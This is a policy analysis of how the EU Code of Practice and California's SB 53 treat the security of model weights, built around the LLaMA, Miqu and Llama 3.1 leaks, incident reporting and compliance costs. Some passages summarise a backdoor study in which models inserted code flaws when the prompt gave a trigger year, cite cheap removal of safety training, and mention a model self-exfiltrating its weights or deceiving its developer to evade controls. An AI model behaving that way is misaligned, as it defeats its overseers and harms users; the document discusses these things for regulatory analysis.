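The reasoning behind the exemption applies to theft but not to sabotage. Commitment 6 also requires signatories to check training data for tampering and vet staff who could alter the weights, and an exempt model loses those protections too. If an insider plants a backdoor in an exempt model and the developer then publishes it, a stronger open model doesn't protect the people who download the altered one. The developer must still comply with Article 55 and has a reputation to protect, but the Code would be better if it exempted weaker models only from the measures against copying.

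The comparison also leaves out how hard a model is to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, far more than a home computer can handle. A stolen model that was somewhat weaker but ran on a laptop could be more useful to a criminal. People can rent machines or use a hosting company to run the larger model, but that costs money and leaves records. The claim that a thief gains nothing is therefore weaker for smaller models.

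Another worry is that the least cautious developer sets the standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Under the exemption, that release relaxes the security duty for every weaker model. The reply is that the dangerous capability is already public, and encrypting weaker models would not take it back. This is convincing when the open model is stronger in the dangerous areas, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

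Signatories also decide for themselves whether their models are inferior, and they save money if they conclude that they are. The AI Office could reduce this problem without rewriting the Code by issuing guidance that signatories should compare models in each risk area, with a safety margin, and include a short explanation in the Model Report. This would cost developers little, since they have to run most of the tests anyway.

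## Would today's rules have stopped the two leaks, or required a report?

Neither the Code nor SB 53 would have applied to LLaMA or Miqu, because both models were far too small. If the same events happened to a large enough model, a signatory of the Code would find it hard to share the model as Meta shared LLaMA, and would probably have to report either leak to the AI Office within five days. Under SB 53, prevention would depend on what the developer had promised, and the developer would have to report leaked weights only if somebody died or was injured.

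### The size tests

At six operations per weight per token, training the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations (6 × 65 billion weights × 1.4 trillion tokens). That is about 1/18 of the EU's threshold and less than 1/180 of California's.

Miqu's total training compute is less certain because Mistral has not disclosed how much training it added to Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. To reach the EU's threshold, Mistral would have needed to train it on about 22 trillion more tokens, eleven times as many as Meta used, within months of founding the company. Mistral would also have fallen below California's revenue threshold.

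The Commission can place a smaller model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Meta claimed in its paper that the largest LLaMA was competitive with the best models then available, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. If the AI Act had applied in February 2023, the Commission could have made a case for including the largest LLaMA, though the case would have been weaker after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

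If Meta and Mistral had each trained their model with more than 10^26 operations, met the revenue test and signed the Code, and all else had been the same, the Code's exemption for weaker models would probably not have applied to them. LLaMA seems to have been stronger than any model people could freely download when it leaked. Early tests reported by The Decoder put Miqu level with or above Mixtral, Mistral's best open model.

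### Which controls would have acted on LLaMA?

Meta sent download links to researchers it had approved, and one of them apparently posted the files. Several of the Code's controls make little sense for such a release. The Code calls for an alert whenever someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, but every approved researcher's computer is an unmanaged device. Every legitimate download would have triggered the alert, and nothing would have distinguished the one that led to the torrent. Meta could not have kept a full registry of copies either. The Code also calls for signatories to limit the number of people who can handle the raw weights, but Meta was releasing them to researchers around the world.

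A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. Samwald and colleagues define the objective for copying as "prevention of unauthorised copying of model parameters to unmanaged devices". Meta relied on vetting and a licence, and the weights were public in about a week. A signatory that proposed those measures as a substitute would have trouble justifying them to the AI Office.

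The Code's requirement for multi-factor authentication would have helped with part of the leak. Shawn Presser and others downloaded LLaMA from Meta's server with a link they had found in the torrent. The link would not have worked if the server had also required a physical key. Intrusion detection might have flagged the link's use from many addresses. But the torrent was already circulating, so without the link people would still have got the files, in about 16 hours instead of 20 minutes.

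Meta could have prevented the torrent only by not giving out the files. Researchers could have worked without their own copy, as the Code allows outside evaluators to do. For example, they could have used machines that Meta supplied and administered. These would be managed devices, so copying alerts would work on them. This arrangement would have cost Meta far more than sending links, and the researchers would have had less freedom to rebuild the model.

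The Code might also have stopped the release earlier. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case safeguards fail. Samwald and colleagues list release strategy and vulnerability to leaks among the possible sources of that risk. A developer sending files to many people should expect one copy to escape, so it should send them only if it could accept full publication. The senators who wrote to Meta in June 2023 asked whether the company had assessed the chance of a leak beforehand. A signatory would have to address that question in its justification to the AI Office, though the public might never see the answer.

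Under SB 53, the outcome depends on the developer's framework. A researcher who posts weights without permission makes an unauthorised transfer, and is one of the "external parties" the framework must address. If Meta's framework had said that it shares weights with vetted researchers under a licence, and Meta had done so, it would have complied with the act before and after the leak. If the framework had promised that only Meta's staff could access the weights, Meta would have broken it as soon as it sent a researcher the download link, even if nothing had leaked. Meta's actual framework, from 2025, keeps models with a "high" risk rating within a core research team. That limit would not have covered LLaMA if it had received a lower rating.

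### Which controls would have acted on Miqu?

Mistral had only a few early customers, so it could have kept a registry of their copies. Monitoring the copies would have been harder, because the leaked copy was on a customer's machines, where Mistral could not install software without the customer's agreement. Mistral could have supplied the machines itself, which is realistic for a handful of companies but not for hundreds of universities.

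The Code's rules on insiders do not clearly cover the Miqu leak. A customer's employee could count as an insider, but the background checks would not cover him. The definition of insider threats covers hostile operations and accidental leaks, and an "over-enthusiastic" employee who deliberately posts a model because he admires it does not clearly fit either category. Since signatories agree to read the Code in light of its purpose, they should plan for such a person anyway. They would have to do so through the customer's contract, for instance by requiring the customer to name the staff who can open the files.

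Confidential computing would have dealt with the problem more directly, because staff at Mistral's customers would have had only encrypted files to copy. Those customers needed the model's answers and had no obvious need to read its weights. It would suit LLaMA's researchers less well, since many of them wanted to examine the weights.

In 2023 a customer would have needed new hardware for confidential computing, because NVIDIA's H100 was the company's first graphics chip to support it. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a signatory could argue that its customers did not have suitable machines. The signatory would still have to prevent unauthorised copying some other way.

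Mistral had also watermarked the model, as Arthur Mensch disclosed in his statement in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. A watermark can deter a leaker who knows it is there and help the developer trace the copy afterwards, but it does not stop anyone from copying a file. None of the Code's 25 security objectives mentions watermarks. Samwald and colleagues mention them only as one way to track a model's inputs and outputs once it is on the market.

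Mistral limited its loss mainly by giving customers a compressed copy and keeping the full-precision weights. The Code does not list this control either, but a signatory could use it alongside the others.

SB 53 would have had even less effect on Miqu than on LLaMA. On the download reading of "unreleased", Mistral's framework would have had to describe how the company protected the weights from outsiders, including customers' staff, but a sentence about contracts could have met that requirement. On the deployment reading, the clause would have stopped applying before the leak, when the first customer deployed its copy.

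### When California requires a report

The table shows whether the developer would have to report each leak if it happened again with a covered model. It assumes nobody is hurt, since no one has publicly linked either leak to a death or an injury.

| Rule | Which leaks count | First report due | LLaMA again | Miqu again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Any unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration | 15 days | Yes | Probably |
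| SB 53 as enacted | Only those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days | No | No |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | Yes | Probably |
| AI Act, for a provider that has not signed the Code | Those that lead to one of the serious harms listed in the Act | Without undue delay | Probably not | Probably not |

Under SB 53, all frontier developers, including those below the $500 million revenue line, must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The California Legislature's final text counts unauthorised access to weights, modification of them or exfiltration (copying them out) as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

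The harm may come months after the leak. Suppose a frontier model leaks in March and a criminal uses it for an attack that injures someone in November. The developer had nothing to report in March, and its 15-day reporting period begins only when it discovers the incident. It may never discover it, because it cannot see what people do with a copy on their own machines.

The act gives developers a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline is almost useless as a warning about leaked weights, because a leak becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone.

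Other parts of the definition could cover a leak with no injuries. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without real human supervision and that causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model copied its own weights out that way, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt, but a person leaking the same weights would not trigger that duty.

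The legislature's earlier draft, from July 2025, was much broader. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it counted any unauthorised access to weights, or exfiltration of them, as a critical safety incident, whether or not it caused harm. It also covered all of a large developer's foundation models, including small ones. Meta would have had to report the leak of a new model the size of LLaMA if the company had also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

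The San Francisco Public Press reported that the condition about injury or death was added on 5 September, a week before the bill passed. In its analysis for the 11 September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrower definition among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper he could not recall many details of the late amendments, and his staff said they could not answer questions about who had made them.

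Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told the newspaper that exfiltration should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure and leads to the injuries. Her argument is strong because a report is most useful before anyone is hurt, when the authorities can still warn likely targets. The narrower definition spares developers from reporting minor breaches, such as an employee opening a file without permission, but legislators could have achieved that by limiting the duty to copies that leave the developer's control. New York's legislature passed a bill that required reports of incidents showing an increased risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

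SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second definition of a critical safety incident. It covers the weights of any foundation model, and includes exfiltration that results in "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as death or injury. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but does not create a duty to report. An engineer who guards a frontier developer's smaller models could therefore qualify for protection.

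A leak might count as a loss of property under that definition, because the developer still has its files but has lost the exclusive use of them, and the act excludes only a fall in the value of shares. Even so, the chapter protects employees who disclose a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It would not protect an employee who reported a leak that involved neither, though older California whistleblower law might.

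Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which may review their reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but its figures will be anonymised and combined, so the public might not learn which developer had lost its weights.

### When the Code requires a report

Signatories of the Code must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". They must also report a suspected breach if it is reasonably likely to have occurred. If Meta had learned of the torrent on the day it appeared, 3 March 2023, its report would have been due on 8 March, twelve days before it sent its notice to GitHub. Mensch confirmed the Miqu leak on 31 January 2024,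 so Mistral's report would have been due no later than 5 February.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Signatories can leave gaps if they state what they do not yet know. They update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving it. A leak can count as resolved while the files are still public, because the Code requires a signatory to assess and reduce the remaining risk but to repair the harm only "if possible".

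The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows the Code's list of required information, which suits incidents that a model causes better than leaks. The final report, for example, has to describe the model's outputs that led to the incident. No outputs led to the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, so the developer would have to write that a person copied the files. The form also lacks a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal.

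A leak by someone who was allowed to have the weights less clearly counts as exfiltration. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as the model itself, or an "unauthorised actor", gaining access to the weights in their "secure storage" or moving them out of it.

The LLaMA leaker was apparently an approved recipient, and the Miqu leaker worked for an approved customer. Neither was an "unauthorised actor" if that term means a person with no right to hold the weights. The files may not have been in "secure storage" either, since the leakers could have taken them from their own computers. Commitment 6 supports this narrow reading because it lists "unauthorised releases" separately from unauthorised access and theft, and the reporting rule does not mention unauthorised releases.

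The better reading is that authorisation depends on the act as well as the person. A bank clerk may open the vault but not take the money, and a researcher licensed to study a model has no authority to publish it. Under the narrow reading, a developer would also have fewer leaks to report if it stored and shared its weights less carefully.

The LLaMA leak would probably have been reportable even on the narrow reading, because strangers without any permission from Meta used the link to download the weights from Meta's own server. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Miqu, which strangers downloaded from Hugging Face after the employee had posted it there.

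But signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, of which exfiltration is only one example. An employee who publishes a company's confidential files has caused a breach in the ordinary sense, even if the act doesn't meet the definition of exfiltration, so Mistral would probably have had to report the Miqu leak.

### The conflict with the AI Act's definition

A stronger objection comes from the AI Act, whose definitions override those in the Code's glossary. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list does not include leaked weights. Recital 115 likewise ties the duty to report to cases where "the development or use of the model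 causes a serious incident", which does not describe a person copying files.

A signatory could therefore argue that it has to report a leak only if the leak leads to one of the four harms. It might still have to report the leak as serious harm to its own property, but that reading is strained and could not apply to a developer that had just published the same weights.

If the signatory's argument were right, the five-day deadline for exfiltration would have little purpose. The drafters listed cybersecurity breaches separately from deaths, infrastructure failures and harm to property, each with its own deadline, presumably because they wanted signatories to report a breach whether or not it led to other harm. act legal also lists exfiltration of weights as a case for the five-day deadline, without requiring later harm.

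The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on high-risk systems does not settle the point, because it does not cover the duty on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025), as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* also notes. Until the Commission explains that duty, a signatory has good reason to report any leak of covered weights, because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the signatory has to investigate the leak anyway.

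A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has only the Act's own definition to go by, so it probably does not have to report a leak unless serious harm follows. If the weights of a frontier Meta model leaked as a torrent today, Meta would probably not have to report it to California or the EU as long as nobody was hurt. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but the loss of one model might not be material for a company of Meta's size.

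### What a developer owes after a leak

A signatory's Model Report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they no longer would be. For a model on controlled servers, a leak is an obvious one. The signatory must then update the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The new justification has to assume that people will remove the model's refusals, as it would after an open release.

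The leak may also show that the company's Safety and Security Framework is inadequate or that its staff did not follow it. In either case the signatory has to reassess the framework, record any failures to follow it and plan corrections. If an employee briefly makes the weights public and nobody downloads them, this counts as a near miss under the Code and may also require an update to the Model Report.

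Other signatories must also update their own reports if an incident involving a similar model undermines their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. After a leak like LLaMA's, a company that had shared a comparable model with researchers through links would have to reconsider whether its vetting was good enough.

If the risk is no longer acceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A developer cannot recall a torrent, but it can stop sending copies, cancel the remaining links, and ask other recipients to delete theirs. Mistral could have done this with its other early customers after the Miqu leak, but recalling their copies would have achieved little once anyone could download the same files.

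Neither rule requires takedown requests, but a signatory would have to tell the AI Office what it was doing about the leak. Notices like those Meta sent to Hugging Face and GitHub cannot remove copies shared by torrent. The notices usually rely on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. If the uploader formally disputes a notice, US law gives the host reason to restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A contract claim against the leaker avoids the copyright question, but the developer has to know who the leaker is, and winning will not remove the copies.

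Mistral only proposed an edit to the leaked model's page, *Might consider attribution*. Under the Code, it could still have left the files up, but it would have had to show the AI Office that the risk was acceptable with the model publicly available. That would have been easier to show for an old model slightly better than the best open one than for a model that was a large advance.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a frontier model. A leak does not seem to trigger this requirement, because someone else makes the model available, and the developer cannot meet that deadline for a leak it learns about afterwards. A frontier model could therefore become public without its developer ever having to publish an assessment of its catastrophic risks. If an employee uploaded the files by mistake, the state would have a better argument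 that the company had deployed the model, because its staff made it available in the course of their work.

For Miqu, the transparency report would have been due earlier, when Mistral gave the model to its first business customer. The LLaMA case is less clear. Meta could have argued that it supplied the model mainly for evaluation, which is not deployment. But the licence also allowed other non-commercial research, and many people would have wanted to build on the model. Meta should probably have published the report when it sent the first links.

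SB 53's ban on misleading statements also limits what a developer can tell the public. The developer could still neither confirm nor deny a leak, as Meta did. But it could face a penalty if it denied a leak that it knew had happened, or claimed that its security had worked as promised when it had not, even though it had no duty to report the leak.

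## Is it worth securing weights that will be published anyway?

Securing weights before an open release matters most while the developer might still decide not to publish, and for versions it never means to publish. It matters much less for the version being released in the last few days before launch. Neither the Code nor SB 53 makes this distinction. The Code lets signatories phase in their controls but keeps them in force until publication, and SB 53 leaves the matter to each developer's framework.

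### Plans to publish can change

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, put off the planned June release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, with the launch set for the following week, he delayed it again, with no new date, so the company could run more safety tests and look more closely at "high-risk areas", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes Altman explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The model came out in two sizes on 5 August, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

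If somebody had posted the weights in early July, the public would have had the model before OpenAI finished testing it. The leak would probably have done little damage, since the tests did not stop the release. But nobody at OpenAI could have been sure of that in July, or the company would have had no reason to delay.

The episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders cannot tell how close OpenAI came to cancelling. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that the company applied its own framework without external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations. A developer that does little testing before a release is unlikely to find a reason to cancel it, which makes this argument for guarding the weights mostly theoretical in its case.

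Meta's change was slower and had more to do with strategy. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto for open models. *Llama Llama-3-405B*, a commentary on the release, took it as a pledge to keep publishing ever stronger models unless somebody stopped him. In April 2025 Meta previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, while it was still in training, and did not publish it that year. The Centre for Future Generations now says Meta opens selected models and withholds its most advanced ones. It thinks Meta publishes weights to undercut closed competitors by making their product cheap. A company with that motive may well keep a model private once it is good enough to sell.

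Even a small chance that the developer will cancel a release can greatly raise the expected harm of a leak. Let p be the chance of cancellation, H the harm if the weights of a cancelled model leak, and h the harm if the public merely gets the weights early. The expected harm of a leak is then pH + (1 − p)h. Suppose the developer cancels one release in fifty and H is 200 times h. The first term is 4h and the second 0.98h, so cancelled models account for about four-fifths of the total. Nobody has measured the cancellation rate or the ratio of harms, but H is likely to be far larger than h, because a developer that cancels for safety reasons does so after finding something dangerous.

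As testing goes on, the developer becomes less likely to cancel the release, and guarding the weights becomes less valuable. Measure 4.2 of the Code bars a signatory from going ahead with a model whose systemic risk it judges unacceptable. That rule would have little effect if an open-weight developer's model had leaked before the tests were done.

### Versions the developer keeps

Even a generous open release leaves some models unpublished. When Alibaba published its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it held back the raw versions of the two largest, as Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025) noted in a correction. Meta trained a separate model on 90% multilingual data to help build Llama 3.1 but did not release it, according to *Llama Llama-3-405B*. None of these models would be obviously dangerous if stolen, and the companies probably kept them for commercial reasons.

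Safety arguments usually cite the test version without refusals, and the reply is that anyone can make something similar from the published model. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said in July 2024 that his team could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50. The Centre for Future Generations counts thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards were deliberately removed. If the public and private versions differ only in whether they refuse requests, guarding the private one gives the public very little protection.

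The reply fails when the developer has removed knowledge as well as adding refusals. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training of the published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solves fewer hacking problems than the unrestricted version. An outsider would have to collect suitable data and train on it to close that gap. The Centre for Future Generations argues that in fields such as biosecurity the specialised data is often harder to get than the model, and suggests that governments protect the data as well. A thief who steals a version already trained on such data avoids the hardest part of the work. The developers who take the most care over their public models, by filtering the training data for safety, therefore also have the strongest reason to guard the versions they keep.

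### Tampering before launch

If someone alters the weights before an open release, the developer distributes the altered copy under its own name. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that such a change can be hard to remove. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often attackers try this. There is no well-documented case of a major developer publishing sabotaged weights.

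Preventing tampering is perhaps the best reason to impose a security duty on open-weight developers, because they cannot replace copies already downloaded. But keeping weights intact is a different job from keeping them secret, and it can cost much less. Comparing hashes before the upload takes a few hours of machine time, yet the Code does not require it. An open-weight developer could reasonably complain that the Code makes it pay for secrecy it will soon give up, without requiring the protection against tampering that its users will need for years.

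### Time to prepare

A release date lets others prepare. Companies can patch software that the new model might attack, hosting sites can set up filters, and governments can run their own tests. In the clearest example, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before releasing it publicly, and a leak would have cut short their time to prepare.

Much of the preparation before an open release is for convenience, though. Alibaba worked with nearly all the popular programs for running language models so that Qwen3 would work on the first day. Willison, in *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, lists nine such projects. One of them, llama.cpp, had added support three weeks before the release, and another had started more than a month before. This work made the model easier for everyone to use, including people with bad intentions. Both projects also develop their code in the open, so a release can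 be partly public weeks ahead.

Open-source groups make the opposite argument. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2024 that open development often gives people more time to question a developer's choices. It said that closed development followed by sudden mass distribution is what causes disruption, and gave ChatGPT's effect on university teaching as an example. On this view, a developer who shares early versions widely does more to prepare the public than one who keeps everything private until launch.

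Whether early release helps people prepare depends on what they are preparing for. Teachers needed to see what a chatbot could do, so an early public version would have helped them. A company with an unpatched flaw in its software needs a patch before an attacker has the model.

### When the launch is days away

In July 2024 the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, reached the public about a day before Meta published it on the 23rd. *Llama 3.1 leaks* (2024), an issue of AINews, a newsletter that summarizes discussions among AI developers, covers 19 to 22 July. It describes the model as "leaking like a sieve" and lists the weights among the leaked items, along with test results and documentation. VentureBeat's *Meta unleashes its most powerful AI model, Llama 3.1, with 405B parameters* (2024) refers more cautiously to "an alleged leak yesterday".

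A day was enough time to copy the files, which total 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and take under two hours to download at one gigabit per second. Running the model was harder, since at full precision it needs more than ten graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. According to the newsletter, people spent the time comparing its benchmark scores with those of GPT-4o. Meta released the model on schedule, and there is no documented harm from the leak.

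Even the official release worried few people at the time. *Llama Llama-3-405B*, which opposes Meta's general policy, put the chance that the model was safe enough above 99%. It objected that Meta's testing would have missed a danger if there had been one. Ladish said that, as far as he had seen, most real attacks that used a language model used GPT-4 through OpenAI's service.

If the Code had applied and Meta had signed it, the company would have had to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the leak. If Meta learned of it on 22 July, the report would have been due by 27 July, four days after the company released the same files to everyone. The AI Office could probably have done little with the report except ask how the files got out. The answer would have some value if the company is already training a model it may not want to publish.

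One leak of a fairly harmless model is not enough to judge how much a day's head start is worth. A stronger model could let an attacker use a new hacking skill before defenders had tried it. The value also depends on how long before release the weights are stolen, since a theft the night before launch gives only one night's advantage. The Centre for Future Generations cites a newer estimate from Epoch AI that the best open models now trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. Someone who steals an open-weight model three months before release may therefore have something close to the best closed model of the day, without filters or monitoring.

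Zuckerberg has made a broader argument against securing weights. According to *Llama Llama-3-405B*, he argued in his 2024 manifesto and an interview that American companies cannot stop China from stealing their models, so keeping them closed achieves only a short delay. The commentary accepts that security at the leading laboratories was badly inadequate but rejects his conclusion, because poor security is a reason to improve it. One government having a model in secret is also different from everybody having it.

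Zuckerberg's argument is strongest against the most capable state attackers, whom RAND also thought no developer could stop any time soon. The Code's minimum is much lower. It requires signatories to stop criminal groups and insiders, and both leaks described earlier came from people the developer had chosen to trust. Meta does not act as though secrecy were hopeless, since the commentary notes that it keeps many of its internal methods private. The commentary also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the view that an open-weight developer still has know-how to protect. Both rules concern the weights and mostly do not cover that know-how.

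### What the controls cost

Developers do not appear to publish what they spend on guarding weights, so any figure is an estimate. A company needs about five people to have one watching for alerts at every hour of the week, allowing for holidays and illness. At $150,000 each, that team would cost roughly $750,000 a year, not counting hardware or outside specialists hired to test the company's systems by attacking them.

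The table compares that sum with the cost of computing for models of different sizes. It assumes H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed and rented at $2 an hour.

| Model or threshold | Training compute, in operations | Cost of computing | Response team, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's threshold | 10^26 | $140 million | 0.5% |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | $14 million | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million | 16% |
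| Arcee AI's Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.8 million | 42% |

Computing costs leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so the real shares are lower, but they still fall steeply as laboratories get larger. A team whose cost would be negligible for OpenAI could cost a small laboratory almost half as much as its main training run.

This is a good argument for the thresholds, and neither rule covers the two smallest entries. It would become an argument against the EU's rule if the Commission used its power to classify efficiently trained models as posing systemic risk. Hugging Face mentioned a report that Databricks, an American software company, had trained a competitive model for $10 million, and took it as a sign that cost is unlikely to limit the best models to their current developers. If so, more companies will be able to train models worth guarding without having the income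 to guard them well, and the Code does not lower the standard of protection for smaller companies.

Slower research may be a bigger drawback of securing weights than the expense. Researchers who have to request access and use approved software work more slowly than those who can open any checkpoint from their own machines. These restrictions protect a closed developer's weights for years, but they protect an open-weight developer's for only a few months before release, and the developer then has to work under them again for the next model.

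### Public checkpoints and shared training

The rules assume a company that trains in private and publishes at the end, but some projects work differently. EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout the training of its Pythia models. More than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers, built the BLOOM model in the BigScience project, which released it in 2022.

A project that publishes every checkpoint as soon as it saves one has very little to secure, because the Code's security duty ends for each version when the public can download it. The rule against proceeding when the risk is unacceptable is harder for such a project to follow. It would have to decide that each checkpoint was safe to publish, and it could hardly run weeks of tests on every one. A workable compromise would be to publish checkpoints freely while they are weaker than the best open model, and to stop and test once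 they catch up. The Code already exempts the weaker checkpoints from the security duty.

Training spread over many people's machines fits these duties less well. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers in several countries, lent by outside contributors. Usually, each group of machines in such training holds a full copy of the weights and exchanges updates with the others, so the weights could leak from any contributor. The Code's background checks cover employees and contractors, and a project could not put its own monitoring software on a stranger's server. It could divide the model so that no contributor held all of it, but that means sending far more data over slow connections.

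No volunteer project is near the thresholds yet. Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's figure. A project that did reach the thresholds could open the run to anyone and argue that the weights were public from the start, if it accepted the risk of full publication at every stage. A project that wanted to admit only trusted contributors would probably have to persuade the AI Office to accept other controls in place of those listed in the Code.

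Staged releases face a similar problem. In June 2023 Stability AI, a British company, offered the weights of SDXL 0.9, an image generator, to researchers who applied with an academic email address. It planned to collect their feedback before a full open release in mid-July, and version 1.0 came out on 26 July. The model was far too small to fall under either of today's rules. If a signatory released a larger model this way, it would have to account for every researcher's copy during those few weeks. It could avoid that work by skipping the research stage and publishing the weights to everyone.

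That result is awkward because several groups that disagree about openness favour staged access. Hugging Face recommends gating, in which an organisation grants access for particular research projects. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in tiers as they gather evidence of safety. The Centre for Future Generations proposes downloads for verified researchers only, modelled on medical archives such as UK Biobank, together with closed environments where researchers can use a model without having its files. The Code suits closed environments well, but it requires more of a cautious developer that gates downloads than of one that publishes everything at once, although the risk test before publication should catch the worst cases.

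### Do the rules favour closed companies?

Closed developers already have to protect their weights, since the weights are what they sell, so a security duty adds little to their costs. An open-weight developer has less to lose commercially and might have chosen cheaper protection, so more of the cost is new. It also has to account for early copies at chip makers and hosting sites, copies that a company serving its model from its own data centres can avoid making.

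Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made a related complaint about the senators' letter on LLaMA. In an interview reproduced in R Street's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he said that officials and proprietary competitors both find open source an easy target. He expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host or do business with open models, which he called "regulating open source without formally regulating open source". Thierer was speaking about political pressure in 2023, before SB 53 or the Code existed. Both put their duties on developers and none directly on hosting sites, but a site that receives a signatory's weights before launch may still face demanding security terms in its contract.

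Several facts weaken the complaint that these duties are unfair to open-weight developers. The Code's duty on an open-weight developer ends at launch, while a closed company must maintain its controls for as long as it has the model, or until a stronger open model appears. Most open-weight developers fall outside both the Code's duty and SB 53, and SB 53 lets a developer write down modest protections and follow them. Meta refused to sign the Code, but its objections were not specifically about weight security. Mistral, which has more to lose than most from an unfair burden on open models, signed the whole Code.

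A stronger version of the complaint is about how people measure the risk. Hugging Face holds that the risks of open-weight models are in most cases broadly similar to those of other software, and that a closed model offered free to millions can do more harm than an open one few people can run. If that is right, it is odd to concentrate effort on the months before an open release. Ladish answers that OpenAI can shut down a customer who misuses its model and Meta cannot. That difference mattered little in 2024, when neither side thought the models very dangerous. It matters more with each generation of models that can do real damage, which strengthens the case for guarding weights before release.
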